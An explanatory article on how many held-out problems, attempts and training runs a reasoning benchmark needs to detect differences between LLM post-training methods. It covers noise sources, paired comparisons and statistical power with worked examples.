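# How many held-out tasks a reasoning benchmark needs to compare post-training methods

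## Held-out tasks, post-training methods and the statistics of comparing them

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with checkable answers on which researchers score language models. Researchers use benchmarks to rank finished models and also to compare training methods. To compare two methods, they train a copy of the same model with each, test both copies on problems held out of training, and credit the method whose copy scores higher. These tests are often very small. Researchers often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems a year, and some studies of whether a skill transfers to new kinds of puzzle test only half a dozen kinds. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect and what they want to conclude from it.

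### Post-training methods

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. Any later training is post-training, and a post-training method is a procedure for doing it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) covers many methods, but comparisons on reasoning problems mostly involve three.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the reward in the usual setting as a single number, often just pass or fail. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model.

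Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in these comparisons. It samples several answers to the same problem and compares each with the group. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The paper compares GRPO with on-policy distillation (OPD), in which the student model writes the answers and the teacher model scores every token (a word or piece of a word). With an off-the-shelf teacher, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy for the same amount of training computation. The main evidence in mathematics is a score on 143 contest problems kept out of training.

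Researchers keep test problems out of training because a model can solve a problem it has already seen by recalling the answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who sees the exam questions beforehand. A simple precaution is to split problems by date, as *DiffCoT* (2026) does by training on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and testing on those from 2025.

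The precaution can remove much of an already small test. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) pooled 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, then removed 53 that overlapped with its training data and two more that overlapped with its validation data, leaving 80. Only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remained.

### Two meanings of "held-out task"

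With AIME, each held-out task is a single problem with a checkable answer, so thirty withheld problems are thirty held-out tasks. Other studies withhold whole task families. A task family is a type of problem, such as one kind of logic puzzle, for which a program can generate any number of instances. Researchers train the model on some families and test it on others to see whether anything it learned works on an unfamiliar type of problem.

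The two meanings of "task" give very different counts for the same benchmark. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. They wrote 24 such functions, trained the model on 18 and held out six. Their basic test on the held-out functions has 1,024 instances. They call each instance a "task", but the instances come from only six functions, or about 170 per function if they are divided equally.

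Suppose, as an extreme case, that one trained model inverts four of the six functions perfectly and always fails on the other two, while another model inverts the same four and one more. They score 67% and 83%. If all 1,024 instances were independent, that gap would be nearly nine times its standard error. But the entire gap comes from one function, and if Pang and Wang had written a different function in its place, the two models might have tied. Generating ten thousand more instances of the same six functions would not reduce that uncertainty.

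Larger benchmarks can have the same structure. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) reports that BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, contains 4,520 instances. These instances belong to 23 task families.

### How small the common benchmarks are

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs two versions of the 15-question AIME each year, on different dates, for a total of 30 problems. Another common test comes from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the easier contests through which students qualify for the AIME. The usual AMC set has 40 problems from 2023, but sets with similar names can differ in size. The set that Liu and colleagues label AMC23 has 83 problems, the same number as *aimo-validation-amc*, a public collection from the 2022 and 2023 contests. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists AIME 2024 with 60 problems, twice the number in a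 single year's two exams.

Other small sets come from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and from Apex, a selection of very hard contest problems that the evaluation platform MathArena compiled. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives the sizes of both. The table also lists three larger benchmarks of school and undergraduate mathematics.

| Benchmark | Problems | One problem is worth | Source of the count |
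|---|---|---|---|
| Apex | 12 | 8.3 points | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | MAA |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 33 | 3.0 points | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points | *UnifiedPlayers* |
| AMC 2022 and 2023 | 83 | 1.2 points | *aimo-validation-amc* |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 points | Chen and colleagues |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | Chen and colleagues |
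| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | Chen and colleagues |

Published gains are often about as large as the values in the third column. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, warned that one more correct answer on AIME or AMC moves a model's score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Averaging several benchmarks does not remove the problem and can hide it. Liu and colleagues give AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and their AMC set equal weight, so a single AIME problem moves their average by 1.1 points and a single AMC problem by 0.4.

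These contests are no longer informative for the strongest models. AIME 2024 was already close to saturation, with little room left for top scores to rise, when *MathArena* (2025) appeared. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) also reports that several models with public weights solve 28 or 29 of 30 AIME problems.

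Research on training methods mostly uses much smaller models, for which the contests are still hard. In *ReAPO* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with variants of GRPO scores between 10% and 14% on AIME 2024. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model starts at 4.17% on the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, and GRPO and a distillation method each raise it to 10.83%. With four answers per problem, each method gets 26 of 240 answers correct. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists testing new methods as one of the main remaining uses of these contests, so it still matters what 30 problems can show, even though they are no longer useful for ranking the best models.

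### Two models on thirty problems

Suppose two different post-training methods produce checkpoints A and B, where a checkpoint is the saved state of a model at some point in its training. Each checkpoint answers the 30 problems of one AIME year once, and A solves 12 while B solves 15.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean score is 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, a difference of 10 percentage points. The variance measures how widely the scores scatter and is the average squared distance between a score and the mean. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals p(1 − p), where p is the mean, which gives 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is close to 0.5 for both.

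Nobody cares much about the scatter of single answers. The useful quantity is how far a mean over 30 problems typically lies from the value that an endless supply of similar problems would give. This is the standard error, and one obtains it by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of problems. For A that is 0.49 divided by √30, or about 9 points, and B's is practically the same. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side of the mean: from 22% to 58% for A, and from 32% to 68% for B. The 95% describes the procedure, which yields an interval containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. (With so few problems the figure is only approximate.)

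Comparing the two heavily overlapping intervals by eye wastes information, because A and B faced the same problems and will tend to find the same ones hard. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) likens this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. A paired comparison uses this information by taking the difference between the two models on each problem, then averaging the differences. Suppose both models solved 10 of the problems, both failed on 13, A alone solved 2, and B alone solved 5. The mean difference is still 10 points in B's favor. Its standard error is 8.6 points, compared with 12.8 if A and B had worked on separate sets of 30 problems, and the 95% interval runs from −7 to +27 points. The data are therefore consistent with a large advantage for B, no difference, or a modest advantage for A.

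A significance test is another way to assess the same uncertainty. Its null hypothesis is that neither model is really better, and the p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The models tied on 23 of the problems and disagreed on seven. Under the null hypothesis, each of the seven was as likely to go to A as to B, like a toss of a fair coin. Of the 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, 58 split five to two or more unevenly, so p is 58/128, or 0.45. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. With seven disagreements, B would have needed to win all of them (p = 0.016), because six to one gives p = 0.125.

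A and B may still differ in quality despite p = 0.45, because the test may have had little power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the proportions above are the true ones, only B succeeds on one problem in six and only A on one in fifteen, so B is 10 points better. If the researchers repeated the comparison with fresh sets of 30 problems, the coin-toss test would be significant about one time in ten, and a cruder test based on the normal curve about one time in five. Studies are commonly planned to have 80% power, and the smallest true difference that a design can detect with that power is called its smallest detectable difference.

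*KACE* (2026) compared a training-free method of supplying a model with context against several alternatives on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The method scored higher than every alternative, by 1.1 to 7.8 points, but the paper calculated that all of these margins were below the smallest difference a test of that size could detect, and it claimed no significant effect on AIME. One alternative lost on six problems and won on none. That result would have looked significant on its own, but it was one of five comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the probability that at least one will look significant by chance.

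### Three claims that a score can support

Someone who reads that B beat A by 10 points may conclude any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest conclusion is that this checkpoint is better on these 30 problems. If A and B each gave the same answer to a problem on every attempt, scores of 15 and 12 would establish this with certainty. In practice, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so the comparison requires many attempts by both models at each problem. No new problems are needed, because the conclusion covers only these 30.

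Most readers treat AIME as a sample of contest mathematics and conclude that this checkpoint is better on similar problems. The choice of problems is then a source of chance, which repeated attempts at the same 30 cannot remove. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. In their data on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. The simple standard error from the example above is suitable for generalized accuracy but overstates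 the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

A paper about a training method usually aims to support an even broader claim, that the method yields better models on tasks like these. A checkpoint is only one product of its method. Repeating the same training with another seed (the random settings that fix, among other things, the order of the data) produces a different model with a different score. The *ReAPO* results on the 1.7-billion-parameter model come from a single training seed, so they describe particular checkpoints. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) averages five independent training runs per method, which gives at least some indication of how much the runs differ.

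The work of Chen and colleagues shows how far apart the last two conclusions can be. They carried out 58 GRPO runs to test rules for selecting training problems, and compared the rules run by run, arguing that a rule is only useful if its advantage reproduces in new runs. Averaged over five seeds, training on the problems chosen by their preferred rule gave 2.0 points more on GSM8K than training on a random selection. A test that compares answers problem by problem gives p = 0.0003 on that benchmark. When they analysed the results on three benchmarks together and let the effect vary between training runs, they estimated a 91% probability that the rule helps. That is decent evidence for the rule, but much weaker than the p-value suggests.

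With task families, what to count depends on the same question. Pang and Wang's 1,024 instances are a large sample for estimating one checkpoint's accuracy on their six held-out functions, with a 95% interval of at most about 3 points either way. But the sample size is only six for estimating its accuracy on functions of that kind in general. A claim about the training method depends on those six functions and on the number of training runs.

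## Sources of noise in a measured difference

When one post-training method outscores another, part of the gap comes from random variation in the models' answers, the choice of problems and the training runs. Adding attempts, problems or training runs reduces only some of this noise.

### Answer noise and problem noise

Suppose checkpoints A and B from the AIME example each attempt ten problems enough times that the share of correct answers on each problem settles at a fixed success rate.

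| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| B − A | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.10 |

If A attempts each problem only once, its score depends partly on which answers it happens to give (answer noise). The score also depends on which ten problems the researchers happened to draw (problem noise).

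The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into these two parts. Write x for A's success rate on a problem and p for the average of x over all problems. As with the AIME scores, the variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen problem is p(1 − p), or p − p². Adding and subtracting the average of x² gives:

p − p² = (average of x² − p²) + (p − average of x²)

The first bracket is the problem noise, the variance of the success rates across problems. The second bracket is the answer noise. It equals the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance of one attempt at a given problem, averaged over the problems. For A, the average of x² is 0.28, so each source contributes 0.12 to the total variance of 0.24.

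Averaging over n problems divides both parts by n. Making K attempts at each problem divides only the answer part by K:

variance of the score = (problem variance + answer variance / K) / n

On 30 problems with the same mix of difficulties, A's score has a standard error of 8.9 points with one attempt per problem, 7.1 with four and 6.5 with sixteen. More attempts cannot bring it below 6.3. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per problem, two attempts remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and unlimited attempts would remove two thirds.

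### Pairing and the covariance term

The variance of a difference between two models splits in the same way. Its problem part is the variance of the difference in success rates, the bottom row of the table:

Var(x_B − x_A) = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance, Cov, measures whether the two models tend to do well on the same problems. It is the average, over all problems, of A's deviation from its own mean multiplied by B's deviation from its own mean. Problem 1 is easy for both models and problem 10 is impossible for both, so each contributes a positive product. The covariance over the ten problems is 0.116. The two variances are 0.12 and 0.13, so the problem part of the difference is 0.12 + 0.13 − 2 × 0.116 = 0.018. If A and B had worked on separate sets of problems, the covariance would be zero and the problem part would be 0.25, about fourteen times as large.

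Pairing does nothing for answer noise. Once the problem is fixed, an unlucky slip by A has no connection with a slip by B, so their answer variances simply add up to 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. The benefit of pairing is therefore modest when each model makes one attempt and much larger when researchers average over many. These are the standard errors of the difference for 30 problems with the same mix of success rates:

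| | 1 attempt per problem | 16 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate problems | 12.8 points | 9.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Same problems, paired | 9.3 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

The savings from pairing depend on the correlation between the two models' success rates, which is 0.93 here. That is high but plausible for two copies of the same pretrained model. Miller considers evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, pairing then halves the problem part of the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If two training methods led a model to solve quite different problems, pairing would save even less.

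### Measurements on real models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts by making a paired comparison between every two models tested on the same benchmark. Across many benchmarks and settings this gave more than 100,000 pairs. Wang's plots leave out pairs whose scores lie more than five standard errors apart, since nobody doubts which of those models is better. (Wang's terms are "prediction noise" for answer noise and "data noise" for problem noise.)

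On most of the benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference with one attempt per problem was close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. For A and B, the paired variance is 0.258, while p(1 − p) is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B. Readers can therefore estimate a missing error bar on a published comparison from only the accuracy and the number of problems. For two models that each solve about 40% of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points.

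Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty in which success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so many problems are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Answer noise is then p(1 − p)/2, half the variance of a single score. If two models have the same success rate on every problem, the problem noise cancels in the paired difference, leaving only the answer noise of both models, which adds up to p(1 − p).

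The assumptions behind this explanation fail for models that are close to random guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. These models have nearly the same success rate on every question, so answer noise accounts for almost all of the variance. The difference between two such models is then about as noisy as the difference between two unrelated models.

Wang also found that answer noise usually exceeds problem noise in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, the standard error from problem noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. The paper's online results table, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which models repair real software. Problem noise alone gives a single model's score on this benchmark a standard error of 1.8 points. In a paired difference, it contributes only 0.22 points, while the total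 standard error is 1.9 points. Nearly all the noise left after pairing is answer noise, which more attempts would reduce.

Combining pairing and averaging makes much smaller differences detectable. For models that solve half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, Wang calculated that a difference must be 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without either technique. Either one alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models used unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on HumanEval, and Wang notes that many of its comparisons therefore fall short of the threshold this method implies.

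Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors on the same set of tasks.

### Why repeated evaluations contain no problem noise

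Researchers often compute an error bar by evaluating the same checkpoint several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. Every evaluation uses the same problems, so this spread includes only answer noise. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model solves 50 and another 52. If each model always gives the same answer to a given question, repeated evaluations show no spread, yet a different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points.

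Scores can vary substantially between runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of software agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent here is a model together with the program that lets it use tools. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

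Answer noise is larger on a 30-problem benchmark such as AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each and described standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 points is too high for a standard deviation on AIME. Answer noise is greatest when a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and even then the standard deviation of its score on 30 problems is only 9.1 points. Their results table has no value above 8.9 for AIME 2024. The 15-point figure is more likely the difference between the best and worst runs.

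The spread across repeated evaluations on the same problems is the correct error bar for the claim that a checkpoint is better on those particular problems. It is too small for the claim that the checkpoint is better on similar problems, and averaging over more attempts shrinks it further without reducing the error from the choice of problems. For example, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses avg@32, the accuracy averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Three repetitions of this procedure on AIME 2024 gave standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.2 points, depending on the checkpoint, so the paper treats differences of a point or less as noise.

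Suppose two methods differed by 4 points on such a test. If answer noise gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a 4-point gap looks convincing. If problem noise contributes a standard error of 2.4 points, as it does for A and B, the combined standard error is √(1.4² + 2.4²) = 2.8 points, because variances add. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, and further attempts at the same 30 problems would barely change that.

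Researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping the results for each problem. For each problem, they average each model's attempts and subtract one average from the other. They then calculate the standard error from how much these differences vary across problems. This standard error includes problem noise and any answer noise that remains after averaging.

Results for individual problems also give a more precise estimate of answer noise than total scores do. When Wang simulated five evaluations on 100 problems, the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual problems.

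Plots of accuracy during training have the same limitation as repeated evaluations. Two curves may stay apart for thousands of steps, but every point comes from the same problems. Wang accepts such curves as evidence when answer noise is the main source of noise in the paired difference. This is often true with one attempt per problem, but much less often with 32 or 64.

### Training runs, task families and instances

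A claim about a training method also has to allow for chance in the training seeds and in the selection of task families. Suppose researchers carry out R training runs per method and test the resulting models on N instances from F task families, with the same number of instances from each family. The variance of the measured difference is then approximately:

variance of the difference = 2 × seed variance / R + family variance / F + remaining variance / N

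Seed variance is the variance in true accuracy between training runs of the same method. It counts twice because both methods have their own runs. Family variance is the variance of the true gain from one task family to another. The remaining variance consists of the problem noise and answer noise within families:

remaining variance = problem variance of the gain + (answer variance of A + answer variance of B) / K

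K is the total number of attempts each method makes at each instance across all its training runs. On a benchmark such as AIME, where each held-out task is a single problem, researchers can drop the family term and let N be the number of problems.

More attempts reduce only answer noise. More instances reduce answer noise and problem noise within families, but not the family or seed terms. More families reduce the family term, but they reduce answer noise and problem noise within families only if they increase the total number of instances. More training runs reduce the seed term, and also answer noise if every new model attempts every instance. They don't reduce noise from the choice of problems or families, so even a hundred training runs tested on the same 30 problems would leave that noise unchanged.

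Answer noise affects each item separately, so adding items averages it out. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each evaluation 30 times and found that effects shared by a whole repetition explained only about 1% of the variance in individual item scores. A training seed, by contrast, fixes one model, whose strengths and weaknesses affect every answer on the test. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error from the choice of items.

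To see how much the choice of resource matters, suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs, the gain has a standard deviation of 10 points between families, and the variances within families are those of A and B. Researchers train one model per method and test it once on 100 instances from each of six families.

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
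| 6 families, 100 instances each, 1 run per method, 1 attempt | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 instances per family instead of 100 | 5.0 points |
| 16 attempts per instance instead of 1 | 5.0 points |
| 12 families with 50 instances each | 4.5 points |
| 4 runs per method instead of 1 | 4.5 points |

Using ten times as many instances reduces noise less than spreading the original 600 over twice as many families, though this could reverse with other variances. The formula is also a simplification. For example, a new training run may do better on some families and worse on others, and the noise from this variation shrinks with more runs and with more families.

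### Decoding settings, hardware and software

The formula assumes that researchers test both methods under the same conditions. Conditions vary between papers, and the effects are often as large as the gains those papers report. Two of the most important settings are temperature, which determines how often a model departs from the most likely token, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied these settings on AIME, AMC and MATH-500, and also compared computer systems and evaluation software. They averaged over several evaluation seeds so that answer noise would not hide the effects.

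| What changed | Effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 points |
| Compute cluster, on AIME 2024 | up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6 for a 7-billion one |
| Evaluation software, on AIME 2024 | none for one model, 4.5 points for another |

Software differences are generally 1 to 2 points, according to the paper, but its table lists S1.1-7B at 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another. Tighter limits on answer length also reduced scores, because models ran out of space before they finished. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the researchers left out the prompt format those models were trained with.

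If a researcher evaluates both methods with the same settings, much of the settings' effect on the scores cancels, as the difficulty of shared problems does. If the researcher instead takes the baseline's score from another paper, the full effect of any difference in settings remains in the measured difference, and adding problems or attempts does not remove it. Even identical settings can favor one method, because the best temperature for one model may be poor for another. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks.

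Some researchers try to remove answer noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, but some noise often remains. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced it to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. That order depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on how many problems the system handles at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the total can change which one the model picks, and the rest of a long chain of reasoning may then differ.

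Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, each a different combination of hardware and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. With random sampling and 64 attempts per problem, it stayed below 1 point for every model. Answer noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for a model scoring near 50%, so in these tests rounding behaved like ordinary answer noise and averaged out. The gaps of 6 to 8 points between clusters in the table are harder to attribute to rounding, because they persisted after averaging over several seeds.

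Setting the temperature to zero can also change the quantity researchers want to measure. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its scores still varied between runs.

Even when a low temperature suppresses answer noise, it may only turn that noise into problem noise. Miller considers true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its success rate was above one half and always fails on the rest. The answer noise disappears, but the problem variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Wang observed the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Problem noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, with similar totals. This shift toward problem noise is bad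 for researchers because they can average away answer noise but need new problems to reduce problem noise.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources available to it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Some of the extra successes came from approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Running more attempts under the strict limit would only measure the lower score more precisely. A comparison can still be unfair when all models share the same limit, because the limit penalizes a method whose models tend to use approaches that need more memory.

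The wording of the prompt is a similar source of noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the prompt as one draw from many equally valid wordings and adds variance terms for the wording and for its interactions with the test items and the model. Comparing two methods cancels the part of the wording's effect that both models share. But if the wording suits one model better, adding test items does not remove that advantage. Researchers can average it out only by testing several wordings.

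## Statistical power and the number of problems

A standard error describes the noise in a comparison that researchers have already designed. Before running one, they need to work backward from the size of the difference they want to detect to the number of problems required.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose B's true advantage over A is δ, and the difference between their scores on a single problem has variance v. The measured difference over n problems then has a standard error of √(v/n).

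A test at the 5% level counts the result as significant when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true advantage were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall short of that threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true advantage must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The smallest detectable difference is therefore:

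δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(v / n)

Solving for n gives the number of problems:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

The first factor is about 7.85 and depends only on the chosen error rates. Raising power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires a third more problems. A stricter significance level also requires more problems. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculates that a study that divides the 5% significance level equally among 40 comparisons needs about 2.1 times as many problems as a study making one.

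The second factor, v, depends on the models and the number of attempts. As in the previous section, it is the problem variance of the gain plus the two answer variances divided by K. With one attempt per problem, v is roughly the share of problems that exactly one of the two models solves (the exact value is that share minus δ²). The calculation of v has to include the variance of both models. For models that solve 65% and 60% of problems, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, Kotawala finds that 1,028 problems are needed, while a shortcut that counts only one model's variance gives 515.

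The last factor, δ², makes small differences expensive. Halving the difference quadruples the number of problems.

Kotawala also checked the formula on real results. For three pairs of models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points, he calculated how many questions were needed, drew that many at random 1,000 times, and tested each draw for a significant difference. Between 80% and 83% of the draws showed one.

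### Detectable differences

By Wang's rule of thumb, v is about 0.25 when two models each solve about half of the problems and have one attempt per problem. The other rows of the table use the success rates of checkpoints A and B from the previous section. The gain between these checkpoints has a variance across problems of only 0.018.

| Attempts per problem | v | 30 problems | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Problems needed for 5 points | For 2 points |
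|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 26 points | 14 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 780 | 4,900 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 14 points | 7.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 240 | 1,500 |
| 16 | 0.033 | 9.3 points | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 100 | 650 |
| Unlimited | 0.018 | 6.9 points | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 57 | 350 |

With one attempt per problem, a year of AIME (30 problems) can reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 26 years' worth of problems. If one model is truly 3 points better, a 30-problem test has about a 6% chance of a significant result, barely above the 5% chance if the models were equal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from its own answers, warns that a 3-point gain from a single run on AIME is usually noise.

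The lower rows are much better, but they depend on A and B doing well and badly on the same problems. The figures for 30 problems are also rough, because the normal approximation is poor for such small sets.

Miller derived the same formula in 2024, keeping the two models' answer variances separate so that the models can give different numbers of answers per question. In his worked example, a benchmark has 198 questions and both models' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use his problem variance of 1/9. With the corrected value of 1/12, the difference falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7.

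Miller also recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, because he calculates that 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference, or 727 with the corrected variance. The calculation assumes no random variation in a model's answers to the same question. This is realistic when researchers can read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model, but not when the model writes out its reasoning first. With one written answer per question, detecting the same difference would take about 3,600 questions, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions would need about eleven answers to each.

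To use the formula before an experiment, researchers have to estimate v from earlier results or a pilot run. They also have to choose δ, ideally the smallest gain that would matter to them. Using the difference they have just measured only restates the p-value. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, for example, two models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, with p = 0.049. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. The same holds for any result that only just reaches significance, since (2.80/1.96)² is about 2.

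### Power in earlier research on language models

Researchers in natural language processing largely ignored statistical power until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined it in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They studied GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was then a standard way to compare models. For each test, they used how often leading models agreed to estimate the smallest detectable difference, then compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

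| Test | Items | Smallest detectable difference | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

On the three smallest tests, typical improvements were much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the reported improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers did not report a significance test.

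Their worked example resembles comparing two post-training methods applied to the same model. Two models agree on 90% of 500 items, and one is 2 points better. The power is about 25%, and the differences that reach significance are on average 1.9 times the true difference. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80%. The formula with v = 0.10 gives almost the same number of items, 1,950.

Card and colleagues limited their analysis to claims about particular trained models because few papers reported how much results varied between training runs. The figures in this section also apply only to particular trained models.

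Human evaluation had the same weakness. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analyzed 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems at Microsoft, in which people rated translations from 0 to 100. In nine of the ten most frequently tested language directions, the median difference between systems was smaller than the evaluations could reliably detect. Their estimates of the number of judgments needed follow the square in the formula, although they describe the growth as exponential. For English to French, detecting a 2-point difference takes 856 judgments, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 3,434, about four times as many.

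Small tests are still common. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined methods for choosing which frames of a long video a model sees. The smallest differences its comparisons could detect were 8.3 to 10.4 points with 200 questions and 4.1 to 4.5 points with 900. Published gains from such methods are between 1 and 5 points, so most are too small to detect even with 900 questions.

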